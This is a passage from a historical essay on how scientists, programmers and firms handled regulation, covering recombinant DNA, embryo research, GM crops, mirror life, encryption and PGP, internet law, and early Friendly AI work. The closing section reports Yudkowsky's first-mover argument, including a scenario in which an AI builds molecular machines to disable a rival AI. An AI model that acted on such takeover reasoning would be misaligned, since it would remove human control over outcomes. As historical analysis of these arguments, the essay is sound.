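On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether Harvard should build a P3 laboratory. Several Harvard biologists had opposed the plan on safety grounds, and a local newspaper had put the dispute on its cover. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been fighting the university for years, warned that anything might crawl out of the laboratory.

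In July the council voted five to four for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). The council later extended the moratorium by four months. Science for the People complained that Harvard had arranged the list of speakers and that work in less secure laboratories could continue.

The scientists' pause made residents more suspicious. Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped to write local rules for companies, told Cambridge Day (2026) that people took it as an admission of guilt, reasoning that scientists would not otherwise have accepted limits. The suspicion was still present in 1981, when an alderman at a hearing in neighbouring Somerville asked how residents were supposed to feel about a technique that had frightened scientists five years earlier. Time's *Doomsday* reported that the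 Asilomar participants thought they had calmed the public, but that newspapers responded with scare headlines.

Yet the pause can't explain the whole dispute. Vellucci would have welcomed almost any quarrel with Harvard, and the biologists who objected to the laboratory worked at the university. The Vietnam War and Watergate had also made Americans less trusting of institutions. If Berg had kept quiet, a newspaper might still have discovered the experiments, and residents could then also have complained that scientists had hidden them.

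The council appointed a review board of residents, including a nun, a physician and a sociologist. The board visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony and staged a debate between scientists. It unanimously recommended letting the research continue under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and adopted the board's recommendations, which included a ban on P4 work. Baltimore, who worked in the city, complained that the ordinance forbade experiments that the NIH allowed.

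### Bills in Congress and the scientists' lobbying

Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearings two months after Asilomar. He complained that the scientists there had made public policy in private. In 1977 he proposed a national commission of eleven people, most of them not scientists, to regulate and license laboratories. Representative Richard Ottinger proposed prison sentences and fines of up to $50,000 for breaking the NIH rules. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills.

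Berg and many of his colleagues now lobbied against laws that their warning had partly inspired. Berg told Congress that attempts to govern the content and methods of research would discourage young scientists. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it in the summer of 1977 after biologists lobbied him, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

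The scientists campaigned for one kind of federal law, pre-emption, which would override state and local laws on the same subject. Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories* reported deep concern that Congress would let states and cities set stricter limits or ban the research. Harvard wanted federal standards that would override Cambridge's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. This put the researchers in an awkward position, because they wanted Congress to stop cities from regulating the research without restricting laboratories itself.

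Kennedy postponed his bill in September 1977 and later withdrew his support. Congressional staff then drafted a milder bill that would have extended the NIH's safety requirements to private companies for two years. Zimmerman, in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, presented it as common ground and said that some scientists had wrongly assumed that any federal involvement meant repression. The milder bill did not become law either.

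Lobbying was only one reason for the scientists' success. Xconomy cites animosity between two chairmen in the House of Representatives as another. The evidence had also changed. In February 1978 Berg drafted a letter saying that more than 250 studies had used recombinant DNA without any sign of harm. He never had to publish it, because interest in legislation was already fading. The NIH relaxed its rules later that year, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern.

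### Two readings of self-regulation

The favourable account is that the scientists prevented a worse law by regulating themselves. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* credits the guidelines with avoiding problems while leaving researchers as free as possible. Baltimore thought things would have been much worse without the pause. Legislators who wanted safety rules could copy the NIH guidelines, and those who wanted to wait could point out that most laboratories already followed them.

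James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the opposite. He called the moratorium a silly emotional response and blamed it for the threat of legislation. Neither man can prove his case, because we can't know what would have happened without the letter. Luck also mattered, since the dangers turned out to be small. A serious accident in 1977 would probably have revived Kennedy's bill whatever the scientists had promised.

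Critics object that self-regulation kept the public out of the decisions. At Asilomar, the lawyer Alexander Capron told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh risks against benefits, because that was a decision for society. Yi describes later critics who thought the conference reduced moral and social questions to technical ones. Yi also doubts that the rules restrained people with money at stake, since researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke them in the race to clone the insulin gene. Voluntary rules agreed in California also could not stop a secret Soviet weapons programme.

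The public's exclusion didn't last, at least around Boston. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local laws helped the biotechnology industry there grow. When Biogen was choosing a site for its American laboratory in 1980, an executive preferred Cambridge, despite its strict rules, because "the battle […] has been fought" there and nearby towns were still unpredictable. The company helped the city revive its lapsed ordinance. It accepted inspections and fees but refused to reapply for its permit every year, because the city could then have closed a plant that had cost millions of dollars. A rival, the Genetics Institute, had tried Somerville, which had no rules, and faced 200 suspicious residents and a possible ban.

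In June 1982, while Biogen was seeking permission to expand, one of its technicians poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. Biogen still won permission, and no residents came to the hearing to object. Vellucci, who by then wanted the jobs and taxes, privately told the head of the Genetics Institute that he would "roast" him in public but wanted his company in Cambridge.

The industry had good reasons to settle in Cambridge even without the ordinance. Biogen's scientists wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT. Companies in California also did well after looking for towns with lighter rules. Still, the ordinance did not drive the industry away, though many of the scientists had feared it would. By 2024, about ninety communities in the Boston area had adopted rules of their own.

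### The Warnock report and the 14-day limit

Britain passed a national law limiting embryo research before scientists could keep embryos alive long enough to reach the limit. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born there in 1978. In 1982 the government asked a committee of doctors, lawyers, social workers and others, led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend rules. The committee's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) proposed requiring scientists to have a licence to study human embryos and making it a crime to keep one alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days.

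The committee chose 14 days partly because at about that point a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will form, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Warnock also wanted a limit that anyone could understand and an inspector could check. Scientists gave up little by accepting it, because in 1984 nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for nearly that long.

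Three members of the committee behind the report opposed all research on embryos, and in February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned it. The bill ran out of parliamentary time. Medical bodies then set up a voluntary licensing authority, while scientists and patients formed a group to campaign for research. In 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow embryo research, and Parliament wrote the 14-day limit into law.

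Opponents of abortion were already organised in 1984, so the report gave a target to an existing movement more than it created a new one. British researchers had an advantage over the Asilomar scientists because a committee with few scientists had recommended their work and elected politicians had then approved it. They could answer later critics by pointing to a licence and a criminal penalty, but they had to give up control over the limit. In 2016 two teams, one in Britain, grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. The International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed its guidelines in 2021, but British scientists still need Parliament to change the law.

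### Genetically modified crops

Companies developed genetically modified crops and started selling them before most shoppers had an opinion about them, but the industry had asked for regulation early. In late 1986, four executives from Monsanto, an American chemical company moving into agriculture, visited Vice President George Bush to request it, the *New York Times* reported in 2001. Although they had no genetically modified products to sell yet, they expected people to trust the products more if the government had checked them.

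The request suited an administration that wanted few new laws. In June 1986 the White House had already divided the regulation of biotechnology among existing agencies, using the powers they already had. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration decided to treat food from modified plants like other food unless it differed in some important way, such as containing a new allergen. It did not require companies to label such food as genetically modified. The companies had obtained official approval without a vote in Congress or much public debate.

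A genetically engineered, slow-ripening tomato went on sale in the United States in 1994. In 1996 American farmers began planting Monsanto's soybeans, which survived the company's weedkiller, and by 2000 they covered more than half of the country's soybean land. Farmers, seed companies and grain traders now had a reason to defend the technology.

The first shipments reached Europe in autumn 1996, a bad time for the industry. That March the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle infected with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), after ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe. The American ships carried modified soybeans mixed into the ordinary crop, and shoppers could not avoid them because soya was an ingredient in a large share of processed food. Greenpeace, the environmental organisation, protested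 at the ports.

In 1998 Monsanto bought newspaper advertisements in Britain to explain its products, but an internal poll that leaked later that year found public support collapsing. British supermarkets removed genetically modified ingredients from their own brands in 1998 and 1999. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block new approvals until the European Union had rules for labelling and tracing modified food. The EU had approved no new modified crop since October 1998, and did not approve another until May 2004, after the new rules took effect. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay was unjustified.

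Europe had a special law on modified organisms from 1990, six years before the soybeans arrived. A lack of rules therefore doesn't explain why the crops failed there and succeeded in America, where the industry had asked for rules. The Warnock committee had set a point after which research must stop, which dealt with an objection that many people held. Europe's law, by contrast, mainly specified what evidence of safety companies had to provide, and it did nothing for people who wanted to choose what they ate.

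Choice and price seem to have affected whether people accepted modified products. From 1996 two British supermarket chains sold clearly labelled purée made from modified tomatoes for less than the ordinary kind, and it sold well until it was caught up in the wider controversy. Patients on both continents also accepted insulin from modified bacteria, which helped the people who used it. The soybeans mostly helped farmers and Monsanto, so worried shoppers lost nothing by refusing them.

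Opponents also had more places to apply pressure in Europe. A few national governments could hold up an approval for the whole EU, and a few supermarket chains sold much of the food. American opponents faced federal agencies that had already made their decisions, but they won when they could reach an important buyer. Monsanto stopped selling modified potatoes in 2001 after fast-food and snack companies refused them, and in 2004 it gave up on modified wheat because American farmers feared losing their foreign customers. BSE probably did more than any of this to make Europeans distrust official assurances, but it can't explain why Americans rejected the potatoes and kept the soybeans.

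### Mirror life

The latest warning from biologists concerns a hypothetical organism, the mirror bacterium. Many biological molecules can take two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things use right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems, many antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria depend on the shapes of molecules, so they might not stop a mirror bacterium.

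In December 2024, 38 researchers published a warning about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They included Nobel laureates, immunologists, ecologists and people who had hoped to build such organisms. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four scientists running a US government grant for mirror-cell research. The group asked that nobody create mirror bacteria unless there was convincing evidence that they would be safe. It wanted work to continue on individual mirror molecules, which could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. It also asked for public discussion of whether to restrict the technologies that lead towards a complete mirror cell.

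The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) put it at ten to thirty years. The group acted much earlier in the technology's development than Berg had in 1974, and it asked for much more, since it proposed no date on which the work could resume.

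By late 2026 the scientists' restraint was holding, but it was voluntary. The scientists who gave the warning do not believe that anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. They have organised meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which also asked the US National Academies to hold the workshop recorded in *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). In February 2026 the World Health Organization published a Q&A supporting clear limits on self-replicating mirror organisms, as ECOticias reported in *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026). In July *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), from the American policy institute RAND, recommended working openly with China, because secrecy would be impractical and an agreement only among allies might start the race it was meant to prevent.

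John Glass, a synthetic biologist, said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that building mirror bacteria is a very bad idea (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Scientists disagree about how large the danger is and which research to restrict. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"), on the Russian-language news site kz24.news, British government advisers pointed out that reversed molecules might help a bacterium escape the immune system but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. Nobody can test this directly without making the organism. A mirror bacterium would also start with less food, because many natural nutrients would have the wrong shape for it.

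The argument over research is harder to resolve. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would help chemists make mirror drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Banning mirror cells would stop almost no current research, whereas banning mirror ribosomes would stop useful work.

Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, an opinion column, lists five conditions that made the pause possible. The scientists agreed that the harm could not be contained, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous work, the field was small, no state had staked its position on being first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own projects. The column claims that all five were necessary, but one case can't show that. Berg's pause held for seven months even though Stanford was applying for a patent and the Soviet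 Union was working on weapons. But Berg's colleagues knew they would soon return to their experiments, while the mirror-life researchers have to keep their promise indefinitely. The lack of commercial money is probably the condition most likely to change, because companies that invest in mirror drugs will want tools that also help to make a mirror bacterium.

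## Encryption and the internet, 1991 to today: releasing software before the rules were settled

In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, gave away an encryption program before Congress could restrict it, whereas the biologists of 1974 had paused their experiments until someone could write rules. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century, governments had the best methods largely to themselves.

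### Public-key encryption

In older encryption systems, the sender and receiver had to agree on a secret key before they could communicate securely. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers in California, showed how strangers could skip this step. Each person creates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the owner of the private key can unscramble it.

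RSA, a system that three mathematicians at MIT developed in 1977, uses remainders to encrypt messages with a public key and decrypt them with a private one. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To send the number 4, the sender multiplies three 4s together to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver multiplies seven 31s together, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper who works out that 33 is 3 times 11 can calculate the private key. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor them.

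The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, tried to discourage this research. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee warned an engineering society that a talk by Hellman's group could break export law, but the talk went ahead. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain that officials, who could not control what researchers published, soon found it more effective to control what companies sold. They could do this because American law treated encryption as a munition and exporters needed a licence.

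Giving a program away looked like a local strategy that avoided this control. A government trying to suppress a published program has the same problem Szilard had with his publication ban, because one missed copy can defeat the effort. If it has an independent 99% chance of deleting each of 1,000 copies, its chance of deleting them all is about 0.004%.

### The cypherpunks' case against lobbying

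In 1992 Eric Hughes, Tim May and John Gilmore started the cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers and privacy activists who mostly met on an email list. Their slogan was "Cypherpunks write code." Hughes (1993) wrote in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* that they did not much care whether others approved of their software, since nobody could destroy it or shut down a widely dispersed system.

A year later a member of the list proposed television advertisements against a government encryption plan, like those the insurance industry had run against President Bill Clinton's health reforms. May replied in *No time for "politics as usual"* (1994) that the group could not afford them and that its opponents could outspend it. He added that the subject was too complicated for an advertisement, that about 80% of the public already opposed the plan, and that the president's officials, not Congress, would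 make the decision. He thought tools would affect the outcome more than public opinion would, and he wanted to spend any money on Zimmermann's program for encrypting telephone calls.

May's position was narrower than the slogan. He pointed out that Washington already had lobbying groups with lawyers, offices and budgets, while the cypherpunks had programmers and people willing to break export laws. The cypherpunks did not keep strictly to this division of labour. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a sympathetic history of the dispute, reports that the cypherpunks also planned boycotts and media campaigns.

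### The release of PGP

Zimmermann had been working on his program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), when Senator Joe Biden added a sentence to an anti-terrorism bill in January 1991. It stated that makers of communications equipment should ensure that the government could read messages when the law authorised it (*Senate Bill 266*, from the American digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation). The sentence was a "sense of Congress" provision, which expresses an opinion without legal force, but Zimmermann took it as a warning of a ban. "We knew we had to change the facts on the ground," he recalled in an Internet Hall of Fame profile.

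Zimmermann had no funding and missed five mortgage payments while finishing the program. In June he sent it to two friends, who posted it online. At Zimmermann's request, one of them marked a posting "US only". In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2001) admits he thought this label controlled where the file went, but it was only advisory. Volunteers around the world improved the program, and in September 1992 they released a second version in about ten languages.

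Biden's provision never advanced, but this mild official demand had provoked a programmer into releasing PGP, the software officials feared. This was counter-mobilisation against a government instead of against a movement. Officials could not undo the release. Jim Bidzos, whose company licensed the RSA patents, pressed online services and universities to remove PGP, but it kept spreading, according to *Cypher Wars*, a 1994 magazine article.

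US Customs began looking into the case soon after the second release, and a federal grand jury in California investigated whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a weapon. He wanted human rights workers abroad to have PGP but could not say so in public, because prosecutors could have used it as proof of intent. The government dropped the case in early 1996 without explaining why. Diffie and Landau suspect that the decision was influenced by a printed book in which MIT Press had published PGP's source code (the version of a program that people can read). Computers could easily scan the book's typeface, and officials did not try to stop its publication. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) says the investigation made the program more popular.

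This was building first in the sense of spreading a technology so widely that a government could suppress it only by taking it from its own citizens, but few citizens used it. When Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar tested a later version of PGP on twelve people in the late 1990s, only a third correctly signed and encrypted an email within 90 minutes. In 2000 Diffie and Landau still called the encrypted fraction of the world's communications minuscule. PGP protected determined people, such as activists documenting war crimes. To protect everyone else, large companies would have to build encryption into ordinary products, and those companies needed export licences.

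### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T, the American telephone company, announced a device for encrypting calls. Officials worried that criminals would use it to avoid wiretaps, and the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative. AT&T agreed to put the NSA's chip in its device, and the government promised to buy many of the devices. The White House announced the chip, called Clipper, in April 1993.

Every Clipper chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies each kept half of a copy. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key. The chip encrypted this key with its permanent one, added its serial number and a short check code, and sent the packet with the call. Police with a warrant could record the packet, look up the serial number, obtain both halves of the permanent key and use it to recover the temporary one.

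The receiving chip would not work until it got a valid packet. But it did not have the sender's permanent key, so it could test only the packet's 16-bit check code. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's own laboratories, found that a caller could feed the chip random packets until one passed, which took about 65,000 (2^16) tries. The caller could then use the NSA's strong encryption with a packet that was useless to the police.

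The *New York Times* reported the flaw on its front page in June 1994. NIST (1994), the government standards institute that held half of the keys, replied that the design had met its basic objective and that nothing else offered both secure calls and lawful wiretaps.

Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's paper the final death blow, but Clipper had other serious problems by then. Only two of the 320 comments NIST received in 1993 were favourable. Twenty-six large computer companies criticised the plan through their trade association, and an online petition against it gathered over 50,000 signatures. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), Blaze suggests the plan would have failed even without his discovery, because a store of everyone's keys was an obvious target for thieves and because Clipper needed expensive hardware just as software encryption was becoming almost free. AT&T was the only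 company that made a full product with Clipper.

PGP gave the campaigners an argument. Senator Patrick Leahy asked why a sophisticated criminal would choose the one code the government could read when there were so many others. Lobbying also protected the freedom to use PGP. In 1994 Congress required telephone companies to build wiretapping into their networks, a considerable victory for the police, but privacy groups obtained a clause exempting the companies from decrypting messages that customers had encrypted themselves.

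### How the export controls ended

American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad and did not want to maintain two versions of a product, so the export rules also weakened the encryption they sold at home. The rules depended mainly on key length. A personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work to break.

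| Date | Change in US export rules |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Quick approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits |
| 1996 | Commercial encryption moves from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department |
| 1997 | 56-bit products allowed if the maker promises to develop a way to recover keys |
| September 1998 | 56-bit products allowed without the promise |
| January 2000 | Key length largely stops mattering for retail products |

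Meanwhile Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had asked whether he could publish an encryption method. The State Department replied that he needed a licence, even for his academic paper, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper. He sued in 1995, with EFF's support. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit held in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* that the rules on source code were an unconstitutional restraint on speech, because officials could refuse a licence at their own discretion, without court review. Groups as different as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the National Association of Manufacturers had filed arguments supporting him.

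The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the appeals court withdrew the ruling that autumn to rehear the case, though people often cite the case as proof that American law protects code as speech. The government then loosened the rules, the rehearing never took place, and Bernstein lost in 2003 because he no longer had standing to sue.

The controls lasted almost nine years after PGP appeared, and for most of that time they kept strong encryption out of the products that ordinary people used. Publishing code was not enough to defeat the controls, but it made them harder to justify. Foreign programmers could already get strong encryption, and open-source software (which anyone may copy and change) had no single manufacturer for officials to license or threaten.

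The timing is more consistent with industry pressure. In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls cleared five committees of the House of Representatives, and the administration announced its own relaxation before the House could vote. The bill was not certain to succeed, since Clinton had threatened a veto and, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001) notes, two of the committees had approved much more restrictive versions. But Vice President Al Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. Changing the regulations himself also let Clinton keep the power to change them back. European governments were loosening their rules too, after learning about an American network that intercepted commercial communications.

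The lawsuit probably helped people who published code without selling it the most. The new rules let them post open-source encryption online after notifying the government, while sales to foreign governments still needed a licence. The Congressional Research Service judged in *Encryption Technology* that the new policy appeared to have satisfied industry, but Bernstein kept suing for another three years.

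Civil-liberties groups supplied lawyers and petitions, and sometimes built things. In July 1998 EFF demonstrated a machine that had cost less than $250,000 and broke a 56-bit key in under three days. Officials could no longer plausibly claim that only a government could break such a key.

### Early laws for the commercial internet

Congress began writing rules for the internet in 1995, when millions of people were already online but Google and Facebook did not exist. A New York court had just held Prodigy, an online service, responsible for a defamatory post by one of its users, partly because Prodigy removed offensive posts and so acted like a publisher. CompuServe, a competitor that did not screen its forums, had won a similar case in 1991, so the safest policy for a service was to remove nothing.

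Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote a short provision to fix this, which became Section 230 of the Communications Act in February 1996. Under it, a website is not legally the publisher of what its users post, and it does not lose this protection by removing material in good faith. The protection does not cover federal crimes or copyright. Online services and civil-liberties groups supported the provision, partly as an alternative to the Communications Decency Act, a Senate proposal that religious conservatives favoured. The Senate proposal made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. Congress passed both in the same law.

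The ACLU sued the day Clinton signed the law. Librarians, Microsoft, Apple and the large online services brought a second case. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down the ban on indecent material because it would also have silenced much lawful speech between adults. Nobody had challenged Section 230, so the companies kept its protection without having to comply with the ban.

A week later the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. It proposed that private companies should lead, governments should avoid unnecessary restrictions, and industry should mostly regulate its own handling of personal data. Ira Magaziner, the adviser in charge of it, had consulted businesses at length. The administration was still pressing exporters to give it access to encryption keys. Officials thus left companies fairly free to collect data while trying to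 stop customers from hiding it. A keynote speech published by Signal, which runs an encrypted messaging app, warns privacy campaigners against repeating their 1990s strategy, since the data that companies collect is now a large part of the problem.

These rules influenced what companies built. Section 230 let a small firm publish millions of reviews, listings or videos without checking each one first. Copyright owners were better organised than people who might be defamed, and in 1998 they won a law that protected websites only if they removed infringing material on request. Websites therefore built elaborate systems for handling copyright complaints, but they were free to ignore many other complaints. A children's privacy law passed that year required parental consent to collect data from under-13s, so many services barred them.

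Copyright law also exposed a gap in Hughes's argument. Napster, a music-sharing program, had tens of millions of users, but it relied on a central index on the company's computers. In 2001 a court order forced the company to close the service. Later file-sharing programs without a central index were much harder to stop.

### Regulatory entrepreneurship

In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), the legal scholars Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry gave that name to a line of business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. Such a firm typically starts where the law is unclear or weakly enforced, grows until officials would find it hard to ban, and asks its customers to defend it.

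Zimmermann had relied on people copying his program, but Uber used its customers as a lobby in New York in 2015. Mayor Bill de Blasio had proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing fleets while the city studied traffic. Uber added a "de Blasio" setting to its app that showed customers long waits or no cars at all and gave them a button for complaining to the city. It also bought advertisements and hired experienced political consultants. The mayor dropped the plan within weeks.

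The method works best when customers use a service often, would miss it immediately and can easily see whom to blame, and when the opponents are local officials who lack the money for a long fight. The firm also needs investors who will pay fines and legal costs while it grows, and penalties that fall on the company instead of sending its managers to prison. An obvious disaster, or good organisation among the people who lose out, can reverse the result. In 2018, after several New York drivers had killed themselves and traffic had worsened, the city council capped new licences and set minimum pay. Uber kept operating, but on terms closer to the council's. Firms without millions of devoted customers have to buy influence in other ways, as investors in AI later did through super PACs.

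### What later regulation could change

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating internet companies after they grew large. Under its General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, people can ask to see or delete their data, companies need a legal basis for using it, and fines can reach 4% of worldwide sales. Regulators fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Companies everywhere rewrote their privacy policies, but targeted advertising remained the main business of Google and Meta.

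The EU's Digital Services Act, fully in force since 2024, requires very large platforms to assess the risks they create and explain why they remove posts. It keeps the older European rule that a website is generally not liable for illegal material it does not know about. The Digital Markets Act has forced Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones in Europe. These cases only partly support the Collingridge dilemma's claim that a technology is hard to control once it is established. Decades after the early laws, officials could still change how platforms treated users and competitors, though at great expense. They have not changed who the largest companies are or how most of them earn money.

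Encryption spread because large companies switched it on for everyone. Apple and Google announced default encryption for phones in 2014, and WhatsApp finished encrypting its users' messages in 2016 with a method that Signal's developers had published. The police objected again, and in 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple unlock an attacker's iPhone, but dropped the case after paying someone else to unlock it. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* traces the dispute back to Clipper.

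In the past, investigators often found ways around encryption. American officials reported 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and Blaze notes that police encountered encryption in only six of them and that it never prevented them from getting the evidence. He explains that police can usually obtain the readable message from a computer at one end of the conversation. His figures predate default phone encryption, so they do not show whether the police are worse off today.

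In early 2025 the press reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption in Britain instead of weakening it. In August the American director of national intelligence said Britain had withdrawn the demand, but by October the press was reporting a narrower order covering only British users. Anyone in Britain could still download PGP, but Apple's backups were vulnerable because one company ran the service and could switch the feature off for a whole country.

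### Cheap software and expensive technology

Zimmermann could act alone because PGP cost him a few months' income and each copy cost almost nothing. By the time investigators arrived, they could punish him but had nothing left to seize. A government has more chances to intervene when a technology needs factories or thousands of staff, as with the bans that Sandberg compared. Companies that build such technology also have investors, who can make their own demands. Uber could defy some local officials, but only because it had investors' money and customers who would notice if it disappeared.

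Training the most capable AI models takes expensive chips and data centres, which a government can find and license. But once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), other people can copy them as easily as they copied PGP. A government that wants to control such a model therefore has to act before its developer publishes the weights.

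## Early AI safety, 2000 to 2014: the plan to build a safe AI without a mass movement

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped to write an artificial intelligence program that would change the world without anyone's permission, roughly as Zimmermann had done with encryption. He was twenty and largely self-taught. With two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American charity that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

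The plan grew out of an idea that the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965: a machine that was good enough at designing machines could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky at first wanted to bring it about as soon as possible, because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right. He soon dropped that assumption, and in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) he described how to design a "Friendly" AI, meaning one with benevolent goals.

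### What "Friendly" meant

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues defined Friendly AI as AI with benevolent motivations that stay stable while it improves itself. They hoped to guarantee what an AI was trying to do, but did not expect to guarantee the results of its actions. Similarly, someone who inspects a chess computer's code can tell that it searches for winning positions, but not whether it will beat the world champion.

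The Institute's researchers thought that most goals would survive an AI's self-improvement. Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, and an AI that wanted to protect people would refuse to rewrite itself into one that didn't, as long as it could predict the effect of the change. But the AI might have to change its own code a million times in a row. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of going disastrously wrong, the chance of getting through all of them safely would be about 37%. The Institute therefore wanted something close to mathematical proof that each change was safe.

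Choosing the goals was also difficult. People cannot write down everything they value, and an AI given the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that the AI instead work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and act on that.

### The argument for a small team

Yudkowsky finished a chapter in 2007 explaining why a small team should attempt this, and posted a draft on his website. The chapter appeared in 2008 in the book edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic.

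He began with the difficulty of political movements. A majoritarian strategy can work, he wrote, if its supporters have decades to build a movement from nothing, make it a force in public policy and defeat its opponents. He thought that anyone unwilling to give their whole life to it should not bother, and that one person's life would not be enough. He warned that history books make the odds look better than they are, because they concentrate on the movements that had an effect, and far more had none.

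He then compared the costs. Raising $100 million is hard, but he thought it vastly easier than changing politics around the world.

A majority might also not be enough. Laws that most AI researchers obey can work if the rest can do only limited damage, but they fail if a single AI can cause a global catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought that whether one AI could do so depended on what it is possible to build, and that people could not change this by deciding to, just as they could not change the speed of light.

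His last premise was a first-mover effect, in which the outcome depends mainly on which AI first passes some threshold of ability. This holds only if an unfriendly AI that gets there first can wipe out humanity, and a Friendly one that gets there first can stop later AIs from doing so or find some other way to keep people safe. A team would then have to succeed only once, but on its first try and before anyone less careful passed the threshold.

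The table shows how he matched strategies to assumptions about what AIs can do.

| What an unfriendly AI can do | What Friendly AIs can do | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| The first one cannot cause a global catastrophe alone | A majority of them can protect people from a few unfriendly ones | Majoritarian |
| The first one cannot cause a global catastrophe alone | A single one, with human institutions, can hold off any number of unfriendly ones | Local and easy |
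| The first past the threshold can wipe out humanity | The first past the threshold can keep humanity safe | Local and extremely difficult |
| Any one can destroy humanity | They can neither protect people nor stop researchers building more AIs | Unanimous, and so hopeless |

Yudkowsky planned for the third row because he expected sharp jumps in intelligence, partly by analogy with nuclear chain reactions. If each self-improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further ones, a single improvement produces about 1,700 in total before the process dies out. If each leads to 1.0006, the process can keep growing. A tiny difference in ability could therefore determine whether an AI improves a little or enormously. In one of his scenarios, an AI works out how proteins fold three days before its rival, builds molecular machines six hours before it, and uses them to disable the rival.

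He admitted that he could not calculate the odds, but argued that caution favoured planning for a sudden jump. An AI that would stay Friendly through a jump should also stay Friendly if it grew slowly, just as a bridge built for trucks will also carry cars. A plan designed for slow growth, however, would fail catastrophically if a jump came. If no jump came, he thought, people could switch to making a majority of AIs Friendly.

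For the same reason, he generally preferred speeding up good technologies to slowing or halting bad ones. He advised people to ask how far they could really speed up or slow down each technology, and then which they would rather have first. Like Bostrom, he wanted AI to come before nanotechnology, and he added that he could not see how nanotechnology would make Friendly AI easier. He considered faster computers harmful because they made AI easier to build but no easier to make safe.

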